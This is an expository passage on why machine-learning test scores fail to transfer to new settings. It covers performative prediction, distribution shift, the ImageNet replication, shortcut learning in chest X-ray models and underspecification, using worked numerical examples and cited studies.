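The speckled apples would have arrived whether or not anybody built a model. In other cases, the model's own output causes the change. Suppose 900 cars come to a beach every Sunday, more than it can comfortably hold. The council trains a model on these records and starts publishing a forecast every Saturday. Some drivers stay away if they expect a crowd. If every 100 cars in the forecast deter 50 drivers, a forecast of f cars brings 900 − f/2 cars.

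The first forecast is 900 cars, and only 450 come. The council retrains the model on the latest figure and forecasts 450, but 675 come. When it forecasts 675, about 562 come, and when it forecasts 562, about 619 come. The numbers gradually settle at 600, the only forecast that comes true when the council publishes it.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general mathematical account of such cases in 2020 and called them performative prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarizes their main idea, performative stability, as a fixed point (600 in the beach example) where predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

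Retraining does not always lead to a forecast that comes true. Suppose 900 cars would come to the beach if the council forecast none, and each car in the forecast puts off one driver. A forecast of 450 would come true. But if the model simply repeats last Sunday's figure, a forecast of 900 keeps all the drivers away, the next forecast is zero, and all 900 cars return, so the forecast keeps alternating between 900 and zero.

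*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying such a model as an intervention, because the prediction becomes one of the causes of the outcome. The council collected its data when nobody had published a forecast, so the data contained no information about how drivers would respond to one. The forecast of 900 would have scored perfectly in a held-out test on those Sundays.

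Bhaskar had a similar difference in mind when he told Buch-Hansen that beliefs are part of what social scientists study. What people believe about a beach affects how crowded it is, but bismuth melts at the same temperature whatever they believe about it.

People's reactions to a prediction can also make it more accurate. The standard example in economic sociology is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. According to Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, using the formula changed traders' behaviour in ways that brought the market closer to it.

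*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that there are practical methods for finding predictors that influence social outcomes and still predict them in a rigorous sense. This sense requires forecasts to match how often events occur, but it doesn't require small errors. Suppose a bank's chance of collapse becomes whatever an influential forecaster announces. If she announces 50% for many such banks, about half will collapse, so her forecasts match the frequencies. If she announces 1%, about 1% will collapse, so her forecasts match again, but her average error is much smaller. The paper shows that a predictor can pass very demanding tests of this match and still have the largest possible average error.

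*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that all applied machine learning changes what it predicts, so institutions should keep adjusting their systems instead of looking for a stable point. "All" seems too strong, because a forecast does not change whether it rains, even if it changes how many people carry umbrellas. A developer needs to ask whether anyone who can affect the outcome will see the prediction and have a reason to act on it.

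### Early sites and later sites

Results may transfer poorly even after researchers have repeated an experiment many times. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Hunt Allcott (2015) studied an American programme in which the company Opower mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', to encourage them to use less. Each site was a randomized trial, with households chosen at random to receive the reports. The 111 trials included 8.6 million households.

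Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, but the predictions were substantially too high. The reports still saved energy on average at the later sites, so the direction of the effect transferred better than its size.

One reason was that electricity companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Another was that the companies first sent the reports to households that used a lot of energy and later extended them to others, who saved less. For example, if heavy users saved 3% and light users 1%, the average saving per household would be 2% at a site with equal numbers of each and 1.5% at a site where only a quarter were heavy users, even though each group behaves the same at both sites.

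Cartwright argues that the size of an effect will carry over if both populations have the same causal laws and the same proportions of each causally distinct group. Without these conditions, a match would mostly be luck. She thinks researchers seldom know enough to be sure of either condition. Repeating the trial may not solve the problem. In Allcott's study, ten trials succeeded, but the first ten sites were not a random sample of the places that would later use the programme. Developers who first try a system with their most enthusiastic customers should expect the same bias.

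### Degrees of openness

Regularities can also occur outside laboratories, though these examples could suggest otherwise. Critics of Bhaskar's followers have complained about this either-or view of laboratories and the rest of the world. Fleetwood reviews the dispute in *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*. He defends what he calls the standard critical realist definition, under which a part of the social world is closed if it shows regularities of the form "whenever x, then y", including statistical ones, and open if it doesn't.

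Fleetwood replies to the critics that open systems can still contain rough patterns of the form "whenever x, then sometimes, but not always, y", which he calls demi-regs, following the economist Tony Lawson. For example, when wages rise, people sometimes offer to work more hours and sometimes do not. Fleetwood also allows for restricted closures, in which a proper statistical regularity lasts for a while in some region. He believes that demi-regs are the norm in social life and restricted closures the exception, but accepts that this is an empirical question.

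Fleetwood's distinction is useful for machine learning because a model doesn't need a law without exceptions. A rule that is right 95% of the time is valuable if that rate is stable, but much less valuable if it could fall to 60% the next year. A rough pattern doesn't guarantee a stable rate.

His definition doesn't help a developer predict where a rule will hold. If "closed" just means that a regularity occurs there, she has to find out whether the rule works before she can call the setting closed. The economists Victoria Chick and Sheila Dow, whose view Fleetwood discusses, instead define openness by the structure of a system. They ask, for instance, whether its members can learn, whether the connections between its parts can change and whether outside influences can cross its boundary. A developer can investigate these questions before she deploys anything, as she can the four conditions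 drawn from the apple photographs.

Regularities can arise without an experimenter, as they do in the solar system. Astronomers predict the positions of the planets with great precision over long periods. Pemberton and Cartwright count the solar system as a natural nomological machine. The sun has more than 99% of the mass, the planets are far apart, and other stars are much farther away, so distance limits interference as shielding does in a laboratory. The planets also don't respond to predictions about them. They do pull slightly on one another, so Kepler's rule that each follows an ellipse is only approximately true.

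A rule can also hold despite much disturbance. Pemberton and Cartwright describe a machine that throws cricket balls over the boundary for catching practice. Wind, rain and insects alter the path of every ball, and a woodpigeon may occasionally get in the way, but nearly all the balls arrive. The machine works outdoors because the disturbances are usually small compared with the force of the throw, and the large ones are rare.

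Whether a setting is open enough to make a particular rule fail depends on how large and how frequent the disturbances affecting that rule are. A packing shed with fixed lamps, one camera and two varieties of apple has little disturbance, so it is much more like the solar system than a stock market. The developer can check this by visiting the shed.

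## What a test score says about a new setting

The apple developer's model got 95% of its 2,000 held-out photographs right. She can visit the next orchard to see how it differs from the first, but she can't learn from the visit how many bruises her model will miss there. She wants to estimate that number from the score she already has.

### The assumption behind a held-out test

A model's true accuracy in a setting is the proportion of cases it would get right if each kind of case came up as often as it does there. Nobody can measure this directly, so developers estimate it from a sample. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that essentially all evaluation in machine learning relies on the assumption that a model with few errors on the test will do about as well on future cases from the same distribution.

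This is a safe assumption if the test cases are independent draws from that distribution, so that the outcome of one draw doesn't affect the next. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that shows how safe it is. For n independent cases, the probability that the measured accuracy is wrong by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

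t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 10,000 test cases, t is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that scores 90% on such a test therefore has a true accuracy between 88.6% and 91.4%, with 95% confidence. With 2,000 photographs, the developer has a margin of 3.0 points, and she would need four times as many to halve it. The formula doesn't depend on the kind of model or the number of weights, so it applies to both a straight line and the largest neural network.

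Test cases can easily fail to be independent. Suppose her 2,000 photographs show only 200 apples, ten times each, and the model gets either all ten pictures of an apple right or all ten wrong. She then has 200 independent cases, and the margin is 9.6 points.

She can also spoil the test by using it to choose a model. If she tries 100 finished models on the same 10,000 photographs and reports the best score, part of that model's lead may be luck. To be 95% confident about all 100 scores at once, she has to allow a margin of 2.0 points instead of 1.4. That margin is still small, but the calculation no longer applies if she uses each score to adjust the next model.

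The margin of error applies only to accuracy in the first orchard, however many photographs she takes. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) includes a proof that the rule with the lowest possible error on one distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a system was trained on and that of the data it receives in use. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of shift by what stays the same between the two distributions.

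In covariate shift, the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) change, but the relation between an input and its correct label doesn't. If the next orchard grows more dark red apples, the mix of photographs will change, but a photograph that shows a bruise in one orchard would show a bruise in the other.

In label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the cases with a given label look the same as before. For example, more patients have flu in January than in June, but flu causes the same symptoms in both months.

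Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If a buyer starts to accept apples with small bruises, the correct label for the same photograph may change from "bruised" last year to "sound" this year.

Most real cases don't fit these definitions neatly. A new hospital may have older patients, more disease and a different diagnostic standard all at once. Label shift, like concept shift, changes what an input indicates, since a cough is more likely to be flu in January than in June. But with label shift, flu itself hasn't changed, so someone who knows how common flu is this month can correct for the difference.

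Covariate shift can harm a model's performance even though the correct answers stay the same, because the model has only learned answers for the sort of inputs it was trained on. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a classifier that learned to tell men from women using photographs in which everyone had black hair, and became less confident when everyone had grey hair. The failure was worse when hair colour was paired with gender in the training photographs. When the researchers reversed that pairing in the test, the classifier's answers reversed too.

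### The same test in two hospitals

Label shift made the apple model's warnings less reliable when bruised fruit became rarer. A medical example shows that this can happen even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it is positive for 90% of people who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it is negative for 90% of healthy people. A specialist clinic, where half the patients are ill, tries it on 1,000 people. A general practice then uses it on 1,000 people, 2% of whom are ill.

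| | Clinic (50% ill) | General practice (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 18 |
| Ill, negative result | 50 | 2 |
| Healthy, positive result | 50 | 98 |
| Healthy, negative result | 450 | 882 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 15.5% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.8% |
| All results that are right | 90% | 90% |

A positive result at the clinic is right nine times in ten. In the general practice, 18 of the 116 positive results are right, and the other 98 patients are healthy people with a frightening letter. An inspector who compared only the bottom row would find no difference between the two places. (A test that always came out negative would score 98% in the general practice.)

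The correction is simple if you know how common the disease is. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 9, because ill people are nine times as likely as healthy people to test positive. At the clinic, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. In the general practice, they rise from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5%.

The practice can work out how common the disease is before it has confirmed any diagnoses. Its test was positive for 11.6% of patients. If nobody were ill, 10% would test positive. Each percentage point of illness adds 0.8 points to that figure, because ill patients test positive 90% of the time and healthy patients 10% of the time. The extra 1.6 points therefore correspond to 2% of patients being ill.

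This method works only if label shift is the only change. Suppose the practice's healthy patients are older than the clinic's and the specificity among them is really 85%. Then 16.5% of patients test positive, and the same calculation gives an illness rate of about 8%, four times the true one. Nobody could detect the mistake from the share of positive results alone, since an illness rate of 8% with the original specificity would produce the same share.

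### A bound on the error in a new setting

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a more general result, which doesn't require anyone to know the kind of shift in advance. It applies to any rule from a fixed family of candidates and to problems with two possible labels:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½ × divergence + error of the best shared rule.

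The error in the old setting is what a held-out test estimates. For the apple model it is about 5%.

The divergence measures how different the inputs from the two orchards are, counting only differences that change how often two candidate rules disagree. Each pair of rules disagrees about some percentage of the photographs from each orchard. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two percentages for any pair. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees about 2% of photographs in the first orchard and 12% in the second, half the divergence is 10 percentage points.

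The best shared rule is the candidate whose errors in the two settings have the smallest sum. If it gets 1% wrong in the first orchard and 2% wrong in the second, this term is 3%. The apple model's error in the second orchard is then at most 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%.

The proof takes three steps:

1. In the new orchard, the model can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or where the two disagree. So its error is at most the shared rule's error there plus their rate of disagreement.
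2. That rate of disagreement is at most their rate in the old orchard plus half the divergence, by the definition of divergence.
3. In the old orchard, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

Adding these up gives the bound.

The developer has labels for the old photographs, so she can estimate the first term. She can in principle estimate the divergence by running pairs of rules on unlabelled photographs from both orchards, since she doesn't need the right answer to see that two rules disagree. But the last term includes the best shared rule's errors in the new orchard, which she can't count without correct labels from there.

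An extreme case shows how much that term can matter. Suppose the workers in the next orchard swap the labels "bruised" and "sound", but the apples are identical. The divergence is zero because the photographs haven't changed, yet a model with no errors in the first orchard is wrong about every apple in the second. Any rule that is right about a photograph in one orchard is wrong about it in the other, so every rule's two error rates add up to 100%, which makes the last term 100%. The developer could not have detected the problem from the unlabelled photographs.

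In practice, the bound is often too loose to be useful. If the family is flexible enough to distinguish the second orchard by its fence, it may contain two rules that agree on every photograph from the first orchard and disagree on every one from the second. Half the divergence is then 100%, so the bound allows any error rate. The model may still work in the second orchard, because a fence in the background may not affect how it classifies apples.

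Some researchers have tried to estimate accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled cases. One method uses the model's confidence in its own answers. If the model gets 95% of the old photographs right, the developer finds the confidence level it exceeds on 95% of them. If it exceeds that level on only 88% of the new photographs, she predicts 88% accuracy. The prediction will be too high if the model is confidently wrong.

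*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods ranked performance well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location or hospital. Earlier studies had used corrupted images most often. Researchers who tested their methods mainly on them would have been too optimistic about new settings, for the same reason as the apple developer.

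### The ImageNet replication

Experiments can partly show how well a test score predicts performance in a new setting. In 2019, Recht and colleagues ran one using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Researchers had measured their progress on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues made a new test of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and they paid workers on the same online marketplace to check them under the original instructions.

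Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three possible parts. Chance in drawing the new sample could explain very little of it, because the margin with 10,000 images is at most about one point. (Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly larger margin, 1.4 points, because it covers more than right-or-wrong answers.) There was also no sign that years of adjusting models to the old test images had inflated the scores. If they had, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because their designers had had more opportunity to adjust. Instead, each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was a difference between the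 two distributions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this difference to a flaw in how the images were matched. Recht and colleagues had matched them on how often workers agreed that an image showed its category. Because only a limited number of workers judged each image, some unclear photographs got high scores by luck and entered the new test. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the scores and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point difference remained unexplained.

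This correction makes the models look better but test scores look less reliable. Most of the drop came from a difference in difficulty that remained, unnoticed, after experienced researchers had tried to remove it. Nobody will have tried to match the next orchard's photographs to the developer's, and they will differ by more than that.

### Accuracy on the line

The order of the models hardly changed on the new ImageNet test, even though every score fell. The best model on the original test came third on the new one, and the model in 64th place stayed there. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar pattern for many other distribution shifts. When each model's accuracy on the original distribution was plotted against its accuracy on a different one, the points often lay close to a rising straight line. This was after the axes were rescaled to stretch differences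 near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors.

A test score can help a developer choose between two models, because the one that scores higher on the original test will probably also do better in the new setting. The score is less useful for deciding whether to deploy either model. A model that scored 80% on the original ImageNet test could be expected to score about 69% on the new one, but Recht and colleagues knew this only after they had labelled the new images and found a linear relationship between the two scores.

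The pattern also seemed to show that unstable correlations were rare in practice. If high scores had come from cues that fail in new settings, the highest-scoring models should have lost the most there.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many benchmarks don't test whether a model relies on cues that predict the answer in one setting but may not in another. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after making the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will do well at a second hospital if the X-rays there also come from patients who already have tubes. It will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

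This model would fall on the line with all the others in a benchmark that contained only the first two hospitals. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that a benchmark can reliably detect dependence on an unstable cue only under conditions in which a strong positive correlation shouldn't appear. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives one such condition, which is that the cue's relation to the label must reverse in the new setting or become much weaker compared with the noise.

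Some researchers recommend benchmarks without "accuracy on the line", a strong positive correlation across models between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy in the new one. Such benchmarks are sensible for comparing methods of removing unstable cues, but their results shouldn't be treated as a forecast of ordinary use, because they include only shifts severe enough to break the cue. If every hospital that buys a diagnostic system takes its X-rays after treatment, a tube inserted during treatment will still predict the label, although the system will be of little help because the patients have already been treated.

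### Averages that hide a reversal

A correlation that is strong over a whole test can also reverse within a large group of cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used four collections of chest X-rays to train 1,800 models to detect any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Models that did better on the original collections also tended to do better on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect rising line).

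They then had a computer search for a set of new images on which this correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. On those images, models that scored higher in the original setting tended to do worse.

Two checks suggest that the reversal isn't an accident of searching so many images. The researchers confirmed it with models that had played no part in the search, and sets of images chosen at random kept the positive correlation. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so the reversal didn't come from simply picking the hardest images.

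The size of such groups varied widely across the seven test sets they examined. It was 6% in a test on sketches of objects, about 25% in one on wildlife photographs and about half in one on abusive online comments. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the MIT researchers, says in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best average model could be the worst model for 6 to 75% of the new data.

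The table behind those percentages supports a weaker claim. A group of images counted if the correlation across models was −0.3 or lower, which means that models that did better in the original setting tended somewhat to do worse on that group. A correlation of −0.3 allows many exceptions, and the top model could easily be one of them.

Even a real reversal may involve a small loss. Suppose 1,000 patients at a new hospital fall into a group of 750 and a group of 250. Model A gets 80% of the large group right and 96% of the small one, or 84% overall. Model B gets 82% and 70%, or 79% overall. Model A is two points worse for three-quarters of the patients, but most hospitals would still prefer it. They would be less comfortable with that choice if the large group contained nearly all the patients with a dangerous condition.

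The hospital therefore needs to know who is in the group, which is hard to find out. In the chest X-rays, models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with disease of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. But one label for pleural disease applied to 68% of the images in the group and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for a doctor to use in deciding which patients to worry about. Finding the group also required training many hundreds of models and having labels for the new hospital's X-rays.

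### When one shifted test doesn't predict another

Two studies of language models from 2025 give reasons to doubt that a model will cope with data from a third source just because it passes an ordinary held-out test and a test from a second source.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on one of two data sets and tested them on seven others. Models usually did well on several of the tests, but each did badly on at least one. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion weights, scored 86.0% on one test and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

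They also wanted to know whether models that did well on one unfamiliar test did well on others, beyond what their general competence would predict. So they saved copies of each model at several points during fine-tuning and used each copy's score on the familiar test to predict its score on every unfamiliar one. Suppose a copy is predicted to score 70% on test A and 60% on test B, but scores 75% and 57%. It did five percentage points better than predicted on A and three worse on B. If both tests measured a general ability to cope with new data, copies that beat the prediction on A should usually beat it on B too.

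The study found no consistent relation between scores on different unfamiliar tests. Two tests could have a strong positive relation for one model and a negative relation for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The study covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion weights. It also compares copies of a model from within a training run, so scores might agree more when a developer is choosing between very different models. But it is good evidence against treating one unfamiliar test as a measure of a model's overall ability to generalize.

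Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined why out-of-distribution tests can mislead. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. In their task, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and one shortcut is to pick a phrase near words from the question. They measured a model's dependence on each of five shortcuts by comparing its accuracy on questions the shortcut could solve with its accuracy on questions it couldn't.

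This gave them a ranking of the models from least to most dependent on shortcuts, which they compared with the rankings from ordinary tests. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. All the models had trained on a data set called SQuAD. The ranking from SQuAD's own held-out test had a τ of 0.70 with the shortcut ranking, so about 85% of pairs of models came in the same order in both.

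Among the five unfamiliar tests, TriviaQA scored highest, at 0.81. SearchQA scored only 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09, which is barely better than tossing a coin for each pair. A developer who used NaturalQuestions or NewsQA to pick the most robust model could choose one that depended on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the best choice.

One reason is that different data sets can share the same shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the supposedly unfamiliar data sets, most of these models depended on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. A model can then use the same shortcuts to pass both tests. This can't be the full explanation, though, because models trained on TriviaQA were among the most dependent on these shortcuts, and TriviaQA was the best test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mainly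 test whether a model can handle their unusual text formats. They looked only at shortcuts that earlier researchers had found, so a test that did well here might still miss others.

Boglioni and colleagues advise researchers to use several unfamiliar tests, whereas Štefánik and colleagues found that one well-chosen test could beat the average of all five. Choosing well requires some idea of what might go wrong. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* recommends asking experts in the field which changes in how the data arise are likely to cause systematic errors.

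The apple developer has a simpler option if she already knows where her model will be used. She can photograph 400 randomly chosen apples in the next orchard and have somebody check them for bruises. Hoeffding's margin for 400 cases is 6.8 points, so a score of 80% would put the model's true accuracy there between about 73% and 87%. That would be enough to show that the original 95% doesn't apply, with a fifth as many photographs as the original test. She would have to repeat the test when the orchard planted new trees.

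## Shortcuts and underspecified models

Suppose the apple model scores 95% on held-out photographs from the first orchard but 80% on the 400 photographs from the next. Overfitting doesn't explain the drop. An overfitted model matches its training examples too closely to do well on new ones from the same source, so the held-out test would have detected the problem. But that test can miss two other faults.

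A model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If the pickers in the first orchard put most damaged apples in blue crates, the model may have learned to associate blue with damage. The held-out photographs show the same crates, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

The other is underspecification, in which several models perform equally well in training and testing but behave differently in use. For example, a model might score 95% either by looking for brown patches or by looking for blue crates. Nothing in the developer's procedure then determines which kind of model she gets.

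### A mark on the scan

A hospital trains a model on scans of 10,000 patients, half of whom are ill. One scanner prints a small mark in the corner of its images, and staff mostly use it for patients they already suspect of being ill. Classifying patients with marked scans as ill and the rest as healthy is correct for 95% of patients. Classifying them by a shadow on the lung, the true sign of the disease, is correct for 85%. Each cue is as accurate for ill patients as for healthy ones, and the two cues' errors are independent.

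| | Mark right | Mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 8,075 | 425 |
| Sign wrong | 1,425 | 75 |

When the two cues agree, the best rule is to follow them. They disagree for 1,850 patients, and the mark is correct for 1,425 of these, or 77%. The best rule for this hospital is therefore to follow the mark every time. This rule scores 95%, and no other rule based on these two cues can score higher there.

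At a second hospital, every scanner prints the mark on half its images at random, so the rule scores 50%, no better than chance. A model that used only the shadow would score 85% at both hospitals, but the first hospital would have rejected it because the rule scored ten points higher there.

This becomes a case of underspecification if the mark, like the shadow, is right for only 85% of the first hospital's patients. A model that follows the mark and a model that follows the shadow then both score 85% on a held-out test, and when the cues disagree, each is right half the time. At the second hospital, the model that follows the mark scores 50%, while the one that follows the shadow still scores 85%.

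D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the original version a structural failure, because the rule that would work elsewhere is less accurate at the training hospital. To fix it, a developer has to give up some accuracy at that hospital. When the problem is underspecification, she can use a rule that works elsewhere without losing accuracy at the training hospital, but she needs some further test or assumption to identify it.

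### Why training finds shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks are cases of the same problem. One example is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but when the shapes appeared in other places it did no better than guessing. It had learned to classify the shapes by location, but a rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training pictures contained no information about which of these rules people wanted.

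Part of the explanation is that training reduces the average error. In the scanner example, a model that switches from the shadow to the mark corrects 1,425 wrong answers and gets 425 wrong that it previously got right. Once one cue works, learning a second does little to reduce the error further. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual measure of error encourages networks to stop learning after they have found a simple predictor. They compare this to animal learning, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a new signal predicts food equally well.

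Some cues are also easier to learn than others. A mark in a fixed corner occupies the same few pixels every time, whereas a shadow on the lung can vary in size, shape and position. Networks tend to prefer simple rules, but which rules are simple can depend on the network. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained treated every position in the picture as a separate input, which made location easy to use. They say a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

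The third reason is that exceptions to the shortcut are rare. Most photographs of cows show grass, and only the exceptions train a network not to treat grass as a sign of a cow. More data from the same source doesn't help much, because the proportion of exceptions stays the same. With 100,000 scans from the first hospital instead of 10,000, the mark would still be wrong for only 5% of patients.

Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story from the neuroscientist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint.

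### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A developer could try to make the scanner mark less predictive by training on scans from both hospitals. With equal numbers from each, predictions based on the mark would be right for 72.5% of patients, and the best single rule would use the shadow. This works only if half the patients at each hospital are ill and the model can't tell which hospital a scan came from.

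In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

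A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the two sources were tested separately, its AUC was only 0.733 for the NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. The combined figure was higher because most of the ill patients came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to be ill than every NIH patient reached 0.861.

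Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by varying only the pneumonia rate at each source. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the trained network scored 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those sources and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The score on new images from the original sources therefore rose even though the network became no better at recognising pneumonia. It may have become worse, but this is uncertain because the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

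In addition to this pneumonia model, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and one of its strongest clues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Later papers often say that the pneumonia model relied on this token, but the evidence comes from the hospital network. On a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence, so covering the token would have left many other ways to recognise the hospital.

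Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained models on data with an even stronger link between source and diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

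DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers that show left and right between one positive and one negative X-ray. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the model gave the negative image by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and only four raised the odds by more. This is much better evidence than the drop in Spain, which could have had other causes, but it comes from a single pair of images.

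Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts that, like chest tubes, work in both familiar and new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in both settings. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a later check of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The collection assembled by computer scientists had both differences, while the three curated by medical professionals had neither.

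### Models that differ only by chance

In all these studies, the data favoured a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues studied what happens when the data fit several models equally well, and one of their examples is a simple epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the number of people each patient infects per day minus the rate at which patients recover. A growth rate of 0.1 per day could mean that each patient infects 0.2 people a day and stays infectious for ten days (0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1), or infects 1.1 people a day and stays infectious for one day (1.1 − 1 = 0.1).

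Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well. But by the standard equations for such an epidemic, the first version has about 153,000 people infected at the peak and the second about 4,300, in a city of a million. More careful curve-fitting to the early figures can't distinguish the two versions, but a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can.

Neural networks have far more adjustable values than this model, and many of those values start out random. Developers control the randomness with a number called a random seed, which also affects things like the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images,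 they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

The copies varied much less on some other tests. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Even on pixelated images, the 56-point fall that all the copies shared was far larger than the differences between them, so choosing the best of the 50 would have avoided only a small part of that fall. But changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would pass the same test, so these figures probably understate how much such models can differ.

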